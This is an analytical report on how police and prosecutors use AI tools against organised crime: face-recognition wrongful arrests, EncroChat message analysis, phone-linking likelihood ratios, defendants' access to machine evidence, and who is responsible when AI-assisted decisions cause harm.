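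Roermond does not fit any of the four descriptions well. Even if an officer there had checked each car conscientiously, with the driver and all the documents in front of him, the selection would have been just as unequal. The rule that chose the cars was at fault, and only someone with authority over the profile could correct it. In the first Derbyshire case, if the allegations are true, the human introduced the error deliberately. Both cases require control by someone other than the officer who uses the system.

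AI was not always the main cause. The Gangs Matrix used a simple formula, and several of the errors about Amsterdam could have come from a misunderstood video call. In the three wrongful arrests, software proposed the wrong person, but detectives also arrest people because witnesses are mistaken, and did so long before face recognition existed. Software changes the scale of this problem because it searches so many faces. A detective in Fargo looking through local photographs would not have found a woman in Tennessee.

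### What case reports cannot show

Case reports cannot show how often such failures occur, because they rarely give the total number of arrests made after a face match. Ten known wrongful arrests would be much more alarming out of 1,000 arrests than out of 100,000. The reports also contain almost nothing about reviewers who caught a wrong match. If a detective notices that the matched man is eight inches too tall and closes the file, there is no lawsuit or newspaper article to record it.

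Failures can also remain hidden. Lipps had bank records to prove where she was. A person with no alibi might plead guilty to get out of jail sooner, and the police would then count the match as correct. Covert investigations are common in organised-crime work, and errors in them are even less likely to come to light.

Police leaders' assurances have the same limit. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* reports that Murray knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse. But misuse can cause a collapse only if someone discovers it, and the Derbyshire review was still under way.

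Counts from the courts are better, though far from complete. The British lawyer Matthew Lee has recorded 101 documented, suspected and disputed AI errors in British courts, according to Realtid's *Åklagare hänvisade till påhittad dom*. He thinks the true number may be much higher because lower courts do not publish many of their decisions. In one of the recent errors, a senior prosecutor cited a non-existent judgment to the High Court to defend a decision to prosecute a boy. The citation reportedly came from an internet search with AI-generated answers. The Crown Prosecution Service already required staff to check such information themselves. The judges found that the false citation had not affected the outcome, but called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory.

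Lee's figure includes both proven and disputed errors, and converting it into a rate would require the number of court documents that lawyers prepared with AI. A police force could work out a rate for its own systems if it recorded every alert, who reviewed it, what evidence the reviewer opened, whether the reviewer rejected the alert and whether the alert turned out to be correct. These records would also show the errors that reviewers stopped. Fussey and Murray were present at the Met's live face recognition trials, so they could count the 16 matches that staff rejected.

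## Can courts and defendants test what the AI found?

If a police force records its alerts and what reviewers did with them, those records could also help a defendant, depending on what the court lets his lawyer see. In organised-crime trials the evidence may be a few dozen messages out of millions, which police in another country intercepted by a secret method. Prosecutors may also have to prove that someone belonged to a group by inferring it from nicknames and contacts. By April 2023 the Dutch police alone held more than a billion messages from seven operations against encrypted phone services, according to NL Times' *Intercepted messages helped police intercept 170,000 kg cocaine, dismantle 60 drug labs* (2023). At one second per message, a lawyer working 1,600 hours a year would need more than 170 years to read them.

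### From the server to the courtroom

EncroChat sold modified phones for encrypted messaging and had about 60,000 users, many of them in organised crime. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police used deep learning model to predict threats to life* describes how their messages reached the police. French investigators placed software on an EncroChat server in Roubaix and began collecting live data from the phones on 1 April 2020. They shared the data with Dutch police and with an international team at Europol, where analysts searched it by keyword for threats to life, firearms, terrorism and dangers to children. Europol sent British investigators overnight downloads of data from phones in Britain. The National Crime Agency, which leads British work against organised crime, wrote software to process the messages and help locate suspects. It then passed the data to regional units and other agencies for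 further analysis.

The Dutch police also used AI. The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), part of the justice ministry, developed a model in 2019 to find conversations about drugs, which it then adapted to detect threats to life. The developers listed signal words, such as "sleep" and "dolls", that could refer to a killing. Police officers labelled sentences containing these words as threatening or harmless, and the model learned from tens of thousands of sentences to give each message a score from 0 to 1. People then decided whether a high-scoring message called for action. Within about three months of the first interceptions, the Dutch police had warned 22 people that gangs might attack them. It is unclear how many of these warnings depended on the model, because the police also used keyword searches.

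The Dutch government's Algorithm Register listed the *Threat To Life model* as still in use in December 2025. The entry states that the model can miss threats and raise false alarms but gives no rate for either, and the impact assessment field is blank.

In March 2021, Belgian and Dutch authorities announced that they had broken into Sky ECC, a larger network. *Data-Driven Investigations in a Cross-Border Setting*, by de Jonge, a senior prosecutor, and de Vries, a police inspector, describes the Dutch work on both networks from the inside. In one Sky ECC investigation, analysts studied one criminal group's contacts and discovered further groups. Software thus influenced whom the police investigated next. Police and prosecutors then jointly chose which cases to pursue. Prosecutors had enough evidence to charge the average EncroChat user with dozens of offences of preparing drug deals, but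 they usually charged only a few of the more serious ones.

Dutch courts have published well over 500 judgments against users of the two networks. These cases usually depend on conversations that investigators and judges can read, but De Jonge and de Vries admit that the selection's focus on Dutch speakers created a blind spot. To reduce it, investigators listed the ten most important users of each nationality and approached the police in those users' home countries. When messages are in another language, the court usually reads a translation, so the defence needs the original wording to dispute the meaning.

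### Messages that a court can read

If software only finds a message, the court can assess the message itself. In a 2022 case that de Jonge and de Vries cite, a court in The Hague accepted a picture of banknotes and the message "it was 428" as sufficient proof that the suspect had laundered €428,000. That inference is open to challenge, but the defence could see the same picture and message as the judges. Whether an officer, a keyword search or a neural network found the message makes little difference to such a challenge. False alerts also do less harm at this stage, because the judges can see that a message is irrelevant.

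Omissions are more serious. The system gave a low rank to the drug courier's message to his sister about the network's threats, but that message might reduce his sentence or support a defence of duress. If the police had also searched his phone with a model that detects threats to life, it might have given the same message a high score. When the police run both searches, the prosecution should therefore disclose the alerts from both, even if the police used one only to protect him.

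A readable message also doesn't prove who wrote it. EncroChat users appeared under nicknames, so prosecutors had to link each nickname to a person. Investigators can do this from the content, for example if someone sends a photograph of himself or mentions his daughter's birthday. They can also use software to compare the movements of two phones, and the software's output may then become evidence.

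### Linking two phones to one person

Bosma, Dalm and colleagues (2021), in *Establishing phone-pair co-usage by comparing mobility patterns*, describe a method for estimating whether one person carried two phones, such as a private phone and a prepaid phone used for crime. It works in four steps:

1. The software finds moments when one phone connects to a mobile phone mast shortly after the other.
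2. It calculates the distance between the two masts, the time between the connections and the speed needed to travel from one to the other.
3. A simple machine-learning model scores each of these moments, and a second model combines the scores into one for the whole day.
4. The software compares how often such a score occurs when one person carries both phones and when two people carry them.

The result is a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 50 means that the score is 50 times as probable if one person carried both phones as if two people did. It does not mean that the odds are 50 to 1 that one person carried them. For that, the court has to consider the other evidence:

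odds after the comparison = odds before × likelihood ratio

The researchers built the method with data from 18 NFI employees, who each carried three phones for at least a week, and tested it on real phone records from 22 volunteers. With one day of data, the highest likelihood ratio averaged 57. If any of 200 members of a network were equally likely to have used the prepaid phone, the odds that a particular man used it would start at 1 to 199, and a ratio of 57 would raise the probability to only about 22%. If other evidence had already narrowed the possible users to five, the same ratio would raise it to about 93%. A court that hears only the ratio could therefore badly misjudge the strength of the case.

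The strength of the evidence also depends on the alternative explanation. Two people travelling together produce almost the same pattern as one person with two phones. If the courier claims that his sister was in the car with the second phone, the NFI data do not fit his case well, because they come from colleagues who mostly travelled separately. Bosma and colleagues say that the likelihood ratio should be closer to 1 when the possible users know each other well. They also argue that suspects' travel is usually more erratic than the employees' commuting, so the method would tend to understate the evidence that one person used both phones, but they want experts to review this in every case.

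This method is fairly easy to test because the researchers published how it works and how often it misleads. It scored 0.47 on a measure where 0 is perfect and 1 means the method provides no information. Averaging the distance between the phones scored 0.42, so the method's more complicated calculation did not give better evidence. A defence expert could rerun both calculations on the disputed phones.

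Links in a chart of a criminal network can be harder to check. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* gives the example of an AI-generated chart that identifies someone as the real owner of a company involved in suspicious payments. If the software took this from a company register, the defendant's lawyer can look up the entry. If it inferred the link from a pattern of payments and shared addresses, the lawyer needs to know how often such inferences are wrong. Otherwise the burden of proof may in practice shift from the prosecution to the defendant, who would have to prove that he does not own the company.

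### Evidence the defence cannot comment on

The most important European ruling on EncroChat came from a German drug case. French police had intercepted the messages with a French court's approval, and German investigators had retrieved them from a Europol server. German prosecutors then issued a European Investigation Order, which requests evidence from another EU country, and got permission to use the messages in court. The Regional Court of Berlin doubted that this was lawful and referred the question to the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU).

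According to *EncroChat* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on case C-670/22, a prosecutor may request evidence that another state already holds if the prosecutor could order a similar transfer within their own country. The request does not have to meet the conditions German law sets for intercepting messages, but a court must be able to review whether the authorities respected the defendant's fundamental rights. A state that intercepts phones on another state's territory must notify that state, which can object.

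The final answer is the most relevant to AI. Criminal courts must disregard evidence if two conditions are met:

- the defendant is not in a position to comment on it;
- it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the court's findings of fact.

eucrim's *ECJ Ruled in EncroChat Case* quotes the requirement that a party must be able to "comment effectively". The ruling did not concern AI, but the same test can apply to a face match or a link between phones.

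The Court did not specify what the defence must know to comment effectively. It left that assessment to the court hearing the case, as Partouche and Berthélémy (2024) point out. On a narrow reading, the defendant need only be able to read the messages and dispute their meaning or deny writing them. On a broader reading, he must also know how the police obtained and processed them. A Lithuanian article, *Europos Sąjungos Teisingumo Teismo 2024 m. balandžio 30 d. sprendimas EncroChat byloje*, supports the broader reading and concludes that EncroChat evidence is inadmissible in Lithuania if the essential technical details remain secret.

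How much a defendant needs to know should probably depend on what he disputes. He needs to know how the French software worked if he claims that messages are missing or have the wrong time, but not if he claims that "furniture" meant furniture. When the evidence is a match score, he almost always needs to know how the system produced it, because he can do little with the number alone except deny it.

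National courts have reached different conclusions. In December 2024, the Berlin court that had asked for the ruling decided that it could not use the EncroChat messages and acquitted the defendant. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had allowed such evidence in 2022. In January 2025 it also allowed messages from Anom, a phone service that the FBI had secretly run, although the FBI had not disclosed which European country had passed them on. German courts therefore do not automatically exclude evidence when foreign authorities withhold information about it.

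### An app as proof of membership

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a different problem in *Yalçınkaya v Türkiye* in September 2023. Turkish courts had sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, to more than six years in prison for belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, the movement that Turkey blames for the 2016 coup attempt. Their main evidence was that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. They also cited his account at a particular bank and his membership of a trade union and an association.

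The offence required knowledge and intent, but the Turkish courts treated the use of ByLock as near-proof of both. The European Court held that this violated the ban on punishment without law, because it effectively removed elements of the offence that the prosecution had to prove. It also found the trial unfair because Yalçınkaya had not received the raw ByLock data or obtained an independent examination of it, and the Turkish courts had not adequately answered his doubts about its reliability.

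The case concerned terrorism rather than organised crime for profit and did not depend on AI, but it is relevant because software can easily turn a link of this kind into a list of suspects. In December 2017, Turkish prosecutors acknowledged that other apps had connected 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without the users' knowledge. The connections were real, but they did not show that these people had used ByLock. A lawyer could hardly find such a mistake without the technical data behind the list.

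A court may convict EncroChat users of particular drug deals on the basis of what they wrote. The danger of a wrongful conviction is greater when the prosecution argues that someone belonged to a criminal organisation because he owned one of its phones, or because a chart shows that he called several of its members. A courier's sister might have such a phone only because her brother wanted to talk to her in private.

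The dispute has continued since the judgment. A Turkish court convicted Yalçınkaya again in a retrial in September 2024. In July 2025, the European Court found the same violations in *Demirhan and Others v Türkiye*, a case brought by 239 other people.

### What the defence needs

To test a claim that software has found or produced, the defence needs five kinds of material:

| Material | What the defence can check |
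|---|---|
| The original data | Whether copying, corrections or translation changed the evidence |
| Search terms and settings | What the police looked for, which version they used and where they set the threshold |
| Error rates on similar material | How often the software is wrong on comparable slang, images or phone records |
| Discarded results | Whether the police overlooked another suspect or a message that helps the defendant |
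| The log of human decisions | Who reviewed the result, what that person opened and whether anyone disagreed |

Courts and defendants need the original data even when a corrected copy is easier to read. De Jonge and de Vries explain that messages may appear twice or have the wrong time for technical reasons. The police may correct such errors, but they must keep each correction visible and give a reason for it, so that the court can compare it with the original. De Jonge and de Vries also warn against deleting data that seem irrelevant, because this could destroy evidence of innocence. Dutch police obtained messages from the phone network Ennetcom in 2016, but some murder cases involving its users reached their verdicts only many years later. Keeping the data that long helps those defendants, but it also means keeping the private messages of people who have nothing to do with the case.

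Error rates are useful only if the test data resemble the evidence in the case. A model that recognises threats in Dutch chats may do worse with Romanian slang. The defence also needs to know whether the developers tested the version and threshold that the police used. Test results for a later, more accurate version may not show how reliable a match made two years earlier was.

Discarded results are the hardest to use because there are so many. Suppose the software discarded 59,960 of the courier's 60,000 messages. If his lawyer reads 300 of them at random and finds nothing useful, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% would help her client. But that could still be almost 600 messages. It would make more sense to read everything he sent his sister and to search the messages from the weeks before the delivery for words such as "afraid". She can do this only if she has access to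 more than the messages the police selected.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar search in *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v Iceland* (2019), a case about bankers. Prosecutors had used software to search a large collection of documents and tag those that might be relevant. According to *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law*, the defence should be able to help set the criteria for relevance, and refusing it further searches raises a fairness issue. The Court still found no violation on this point, partly because the defendants had not formally asked a judge to order access. Defence lawyers therefore have to ask for specific searches early and explain why they need them.

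In *State v Arteaga* (2023), a robbery case, a New Jersey appeals court applied similar reasoning to face recognition. It ordered the prosecution to disclose information about the software, its error rates, the other candidates it had returned and the analyst who had chosen the defendant. The other candidates are especially useful because, if the software gave three men nearly the same score, the jury should know that an analyst chose one of them.

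The log should show how the police got from the output to the defendant. It cannot prove that the recorded reasons were genuine, and the allegations about a detective's decision logs in Derbyshire raise the same doubt. The defence lawyer therefore needs to question the person who made the decision. She may also need an expert, and a defendant who cannot pay for one may gain little from receiving the technical documents. The EU's AI Act helps only partly, because its right to an explanation does not cover analysis tools outside the high-risk list.

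### Why prosecutors want secrecy

Prosecutors have reasons to withhold some of this material. If they disclose how they broke into a phone network, other networks can repair the same weakness, and criminals who learn the search terms can choose different code words. An archive may also reveal other investigations, and it contains private messages from people who are not on trial. Software suppliers may want to protect trade secrets.

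Evidence from abroad can also be hard to test. France has refused to disclose how it obtained and processed EncroChat messages, citing national defence secrecy, as Computer Weekly's *European Court of Justice ruling on EncroChat* explains. A German prosecutor cannot give defendants information that France never supplied. If a country revealed a partner's methods against the partner's wishes, the partner might share less next time.

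These reasons justify different limits. The privacy of other users is a reason not to publish an archive, but a lawyer could search it under a duty of confidentiality. Protecting a police method may justify keeping secret the code used to break into the server, but it does not justify withholding a translation program's error rate from the defence. A list of old code words becomes less sensitive once the network has closed.

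Courts have found several compromises, mostly in the Netherlands. According to de Jonge and de Vries, some Dutch courts have let the defence read other people's messages or have allowed keyword searches of a whole archive. In a Sky ECC case, the defence received the original interception warrant, but the court considered it irrelevant which other contacts the police had identified. Lawyers can also search material with Hansken, the platform the police use, and since 2023 they have been able to do so from their own offices, according to Hansken (2023). However, the authorities still tailor the selection of material to the case, so lawyers cannot find the sister's message if it is outside that selection.

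In April 2022, France's Constitutional Council upheld the use of secret state methods to obtain data, noting that the case file must contain the authorisation, the results and a statement from the technical service certifying the results. Such a statement makes an official answerable for the results but does not let the defence test them. An independent expert with security clearance could test them and report to the court without revealing the method. This would help most if the defence could submit questions to the expert beforehand.

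European human rights law allows courts to withhold some evidence from the defence, but the procedure must compensate for the difficulties this causes. If no compromise lets anyone outside the prosecution check a decisive result, the court should exclude it. The police might still be able to prove the case with messages, surveillance or seized drugs.

### Proposed rules for machine evidence

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Hundreds of Post Office branch managers were convicted after faulty accounting software made it look as if money was missing. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing how courts treat evidence from software. With AI, proof that the system worked properly would not show that its result was correct, because a face recognition system can work as its developers intended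 and still select the wrong person.

The United States has considered a more specific rule for its federal courts. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the August 2025 draft of Rule 707, which covers machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. If the same evidence would have to meet the standard for expert testimony when given by a person, the machine's output would have to meet it too. It would have to help the court, rest on sufficient data, and come from reliable methods applied reliably to the case.

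The draft received a mixed response. The American Bar Association considers it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) objects that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A rule for admitting a machine's output without an expert could indeed tempt parties to leave the expert out. The defence would then have nobody to ask how the system reached its answer or why the police chose a particular threshold.

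The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules was not recommending action on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for now, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). It had revised the draft and planned further study. Its supervising committee agreed in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, and LexVisio reports plans for a conference on the rule in autumn 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

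Even if the rule took effect, it would cover only some of the AI used against organised crime. It could apply to a likelihood ratio for two phones if the prosecution offered the ratio without an expert. It would not normally apply to software that only found a message, because the message is the evidence. Nor would it give the defence access to the messages the software did not select. Most federal evidence rules also do not apply when a judge decides whether to issue an arrest or search warrant. Police could therefore use an unreliable match to obtain a warrant long before a trial court examined the match.

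## Who should answer when an AI-assisted decision does harm?

If a trial court eventually rejects an unreliable match, the defendant may go free, but he may still not know why the police picked him. Nobody has compensated him for the job he lost or made the mistake less likely to happen again.

### Explaining, punishing, paying and changing

Answering for a decision can mean explaining it, accepting discipline or punishment, paying compensation, or changing the practice behind it. The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit led to some of each. Green (2022) recounts in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and said the force had disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city later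 agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change how police use face recognition. But the city settled without admitting liability, so no court decided who was at fault.

Punishment is fair only if the person punished did wrong and could have acted differently. A state can compensate an innocent man for his days in jail even if every official acted reasonably. Changing a practice requires authority over it, which the person who made the mistake often lacks. For example, an analyst can explain what she saw on her screen but can't change the threshold that produced the alert.

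Explanation also depends on records. Thorne argues that the purpose of checking AI-generated material is to keep responsibility with someone who can account for where the evidence came from.

### Can there be harm with nobody to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in an article of that name in 2004. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its maker cannot predict its behaviour and its operator cannot fully control it. Matthias concluded that in such cases nobody has enough control to deserve the blame.

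One reply is that people can foresee how often a system will err even if they cannot foresee a particular error. Suppose tests show that 2% of a program's links between phones and people are wrong. A police force that accepts 10,000 links should expect about 200 of them to be false. If it arrests people based on the links alone, it cannot call the resulting wrongful arrests unforeseeable. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on how people design systems and assign duties around them. People can refuse to use a system for which nobody could answer.

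These replies don't remove the gap entirely. A force might test a system carefully and still encounter an error that no reasonable test would have revealed. In that case perhaps nobody deserves punishment, though the victim still has a good claim to compensation.

Organisations had a similar difficulty long before AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called it "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Many officials contribute to a decision, and each contribution may be too small or too ordinary to look like the cause of the harm. Thompson thought each official should answer for their own contribution, unless ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected putting all the blame on the person at the top, because that person may have known nothing. He also rejected blaming only the organisation, because its members can hide behind it.

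Holding the individual at fault responsible works well when someone ignored a warning, but poorly when several people each made a small, excusable mistake. The law can still help the victim by making more than one body liable for the full sum. In *Kočner v Europol* (2024), intimate messages from a Slovak suspect's phone reached the press after Europol and the Slovak authorities had both handled the data. The EU Court of Justice held that Europol and the member state were jointly liable for unlawful processing in such a case, so the victim did not have to prove which of them had caused the leak. It awarded him €2,000.

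Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, whereas a human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technical system and the people who built it. Her examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, after which the operators received more attention than the confusing design of the controls.

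But the person closest to a failure may still have had a good deal of control. The Detroit detectives had a written warning that the match was only a lead, and they had more than a year between the theft and the arrest to look for other evidence. Calling them a crumple zone would excuse too much. The term fits much better for an analyst who must clear an alert every two minutes.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

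Ben Green's article makes the most detailed case for moving responsibility from the operator to people higher up. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. He collected 41 policy documents on such oversight in government and sorted them by what they require of people. They include 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child protection.

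| Main demand | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No decisions by automation alone, or safeguards for them | 20 | A nominal human role is enough to avoid the rule, and most high-stakes uses already have one |
| Human discretion over the final decision | 14 | People often follow wrong advice and override good advice |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | The policies don't define it, and the usual measures rarely improve decisions |

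The first flaw Green finds is that these policies lack evidence. He argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. Part of the reason is that governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. He adds that training and explanations do not solve this.

The second flaw follows from the first, because if oversight doesn't work, promising it makes a bad system look acceptable. Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from the risk program COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory. The score is useless if it must not change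 any sentence, and if it may, there needs to be a better safeguard than the discretion it influences.

The promise of human oversight also shifts blame down to the people who use the system. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a second opinion when critics objected. After Williams's arrest, representatives of all three companies behind the face recognition system blamed the people who had used it. Green thinks the police chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility, because they had introduced poorly tested technology, known to work less well on black faces, in a largely black city. According to Green, the chief had put the system's error rate at 96%.

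Green therefore proposes institutional oversight in two stages. In the first, an agency must justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. It has to check whether the use is so unjust that no degree of accuracy could save it. He puts police face recognition in that category. For other uses, the agency compares how much individual discretion the decision needs with how far tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy:

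- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most of the work.
- If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.
- In mixed cases people should decide alone by default, unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The agency must also test people and software together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who will use the system. After introducing the system, the agency must keep monitoring how staff respond to it.

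In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the system without approval. Green modelled this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. If the system later does harm, the first question would be whether the agency should have adopted it, and the second would be whether the operator checked carefully.

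### Does institutional oversight excuse the officer?

Green concedes that the Detroit police could have investigated more thoroughly, so he is arguing about who bears most of the responsibility. His argument is convincing for errors that a system's design makes likely. But he says the arrest was based solely on the face match, which leaves out the line-up. Buying the software explains how Williams's name reached the detectives, but not why they showed his photograph to a consultant who had not seen the theft.

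One person's responsibility for a harm does not reduce another's. A chief can deserve blame for buying an unreliable system without the detective deserving any less for ignoring a warning about it. If officers expected their superiors to answer for everything, they would have less reason to look closely at each case. Officers still need to check for errors that even a thorough approval process cannot rule out, such as a suspect who is eight inches too tall.

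Approval by elected politicians does not guarantee that a system is lawful. The parliaments of Hesse and Hamburg authorised automated police analysis, but Germany's Constitutional Court found the provisions unconstitutional. A public review of systems used against organised crime might also reveal methods that criminals could then evade. An agency could publish a system's purpose and error rates and show its search terms only to a reviewing body with security clearance, but outsiders would then have to trust that body.

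Institutional oversight is compatible with individual responsibility if the rules define the limits of each. A reasonable rule is that an officer answers for what they knew or should have known, if they had the time and authority to act on it. The organisation answers for giving them the information, time and authority, and for the errors that remain when everyone does the job properly. Officers would then be responsible for ignoring a warning or falsifying a statement, but not for failing to check 200 alerts in a day.

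### A wrong link and an arrest

In a hypothetical German case, software links a courier's prepaid phone to a delivery driver's private phone because the two phones travelled together on eleven days. But the prepaid phone belongs to a colleague who rides in the same van. The supplier knows from its tests that links between people who travel together are often wrong, and mentions this once in a long manual. The police force never told its analysts about the problem, and it expects each of them to clear 200 alerts in an eight-hour shift, which allows 2.4 minutes per alert.

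An analyst approves the link in two minutes. Her screen shows a score and a line between two phones, and opening the phone-mast records would take her 15 minutes. The case file then names the driver as the user of the prepaid phone. A prosecutor relies on the file to get a warrant from a judge, and officers arrest the driver at work. He tells them he has never owned the phone. He spends nine days in custody before his employer's delivery records clear him, and he loses his job.

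| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed | What present German law could hold it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Links between people who travel together were often wrong | The software, the display or the warning | The contract with the police; a claim by the driver if he proves that a defect led to his arrest |
| Police force | The workload, and the manual's contents if anyone had read it | The quota, the training and the evidence it requires for a link | Data protection duties; claims for its staff's errors, which the state pays; discipline for managers |
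| Analyst | The score, but not the weakness | Her approval, at the cost of missing the quota | Discipline for a culpable breach of duty; repaying the state only for intent or gross negligence |
| Arresting officer | A judge had issued a warrant | How quickly the driver's denial reached the investigators | Usually nothing for carrying out a valid warrant |
| Prosecutor | The file's claim, but not the score behind it | The warrant application, by asking what the claim rested on | Discipline in serious cases; the state pays if the application was indefensible |
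| State | Its police used such software with few analysts | The rules on testing, and the staffing | Compensation for the detention without proof of fault; wider damages if an official culpably broke a duty |

The police force bears the most responsibility. If 5% of the links are wrong, each analyst receives ten wrong links per shift, and the force could have worked this out before it set the quota. The supplier comes next, because it knew of a specific weakness and could have put a warning beside the score.

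The prosecutor probably bears more responsibility than the analyst. She had days to check the claim, while the analyst had only minutes, and German law obliges prosecutors to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. She could have learned that the claim came from a score by asking the police one question. The analyst should have marked the link as unverified if the system allowed it, but her share of the responsibility is small. It would be larger if the mast records had been one click away and she had handled only twenty alerts that day.

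Whoever wrote the file made matters worse by recording an estimate as a fact. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between data based on facts and data based on personal assessments. The file could have said, "The software links this phone to the driver, and an analyst approved the link without opening the records," which would have alerted everyone who read it afterwards.

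The AI Act's requirement that overseers have training and authority may add to this once it applies. But Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that outsiders can observe such procedures more easily than they can tell whether an overseer is able to correct a system. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, has a commercial interest in the subject, but the driver's case supports his point. The police could produce the analyst's training certificate, and the driver would still struggle to prove that nobody could have caught the error in two minutes.

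### Police discipline

Discipline is the most direct way to hold an officer responsible, and British police forces are beginning to use it for AI. In October 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) warned police chiefs that officers risked committing misconduct unknowingly because they did not understand what uses of AI their force allowed. The IOPC was running two independent investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI, and knew of other cases that forces had handled themselves. Its head, Rachel Watson, said officers could be investigated for using AI to speed up a process when they believed they were doing the right thing. She wants clear policies that forces update often, and practical training in using AI.

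The warning implies that police leaders are partly responsible, and Green would agree. If a force's rules are as hard to follow as Derbyshire's conditions for Copilot, punishing staff who break them by accident would do little to fix the rules. Watson's point does not excuse an officer who knowingly invents evidence, since that is prohibited with or without an AI policy. The allegations in Derbyshire remain unproven, and any finding would need to establish what the detectives knew as well as what they typed.

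National training puts more weight on the user. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) sums up its Copilot course as "Use. Check. Own." Users remain accountable for whatever Copilot generates, and they may not use it for material that forms part of the evidence unless their force has specifically approved this. Holding users accountable is fair when they have the sources and the time to read them. If a force counts on savings that leave no time for checking, the officer takes the blame for a decision made higher up. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2026) does give forces duties too, including providing a way for staff and the public to complain about a system.

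Luck's *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately* reports that Watson told the Financial Times that misuse of AI could cause trials to collapse. An officer who fears dismissal may hide the fact that AI helped to write a statement, and the defence then cannot ask about it. Forces could reduce this risk by being more lenient with officers who promptly disclose an honest mistake, and by treating concealment as an offence in itself.

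Senior officers can lose their posts without a disciplinary finding. After the errors at West Midlands Police, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Craig Guildford, and he later retired, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar*. Henrys reports that his acting successor apologised for the force's failings. This political accountability came much faster than the watchdog's investigation, but it settled less, because Guildford's retirement did not establish who copied the false match into the report or who should have checked it.

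The disciplinary process can continue after an officer retires. In October 2026 the IOPC reported that another former chief constable, whose case had nothing to do with AI, would have lost his job if he had not retired while under investigation. He can no longer work in policing.

### Damages from the state

A victim is usually more likely to get compensation from the state than from an individual officer, who may have little money. The European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to compensation if the state arrests or detains them in breach of the Convention's rules on liberty. For an arrest on suspicion of a crime, those rules require facts or information that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed the offence. A mistaken suspicion can meet this standard, so an innocent person does not automatically have a claim.

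In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), a terrorism case, the House of Lords held that an arresting officer may form a reasonable suspicion from a briefing by colleagues, and that the suspicion is judged by the information in that officer's mind. If an analyst approves a wrong link and a briefing presents it as intelligence, the officer may therefore act lawfully, and the arrested man may lose a claim for false imprisonment even though the police as a whole could have found the error.

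He could still argue that the police processed inaccurate data about him unlawfully. Data protection law in the EU and Britain allows compensation, including for distress. But he would first have to find out that the briefing was based on a link made by software, and then show that the police had broken the law, since a mistaken conclusion is not always unlawful.

German law is more generous in one respect. If prosecutors drop the case or a court acquits the suspect, the state normally pays a fixed sum for each day in custody and covers proven financial losses, whether or not anyone made a mistake. The driver could therefore recover lost wages without proving whose error it was. This is the best financial answer to the problem of many hands. But the state can pay without anyone investigating the quota or the display, so the next driver may face the same error.

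American lawsuits more often examine who did what. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes one that the civil liberties group helped to bring. Williams accused the detective of misleading the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and the city of having no policy on face recognition and not training its officers in the dangers. Dividing the claims this way would suit the driver's case well, because it distinguishes between what one person concealed and what the organisation failed to provide.

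### What Detroit changed

The settlement went well beyond the payment. It appears in full in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), which lets the court enforce it for four years, until June 2028. Its rules apply at several points before an arrest:

- Police may run a face search only on a still image, and only for certain violent crimes or a serious home invasion.
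- A second examiner and a supervisor must confirm any lead.
- A face match does not justify a line-up. The police first need independent, reliable evidence that the suspect committed the crime.
- The witness must have seen the offender in person. An officer who does not know who the suspect is shows the photographs one at a time, and the picture that the software found may not be among them.
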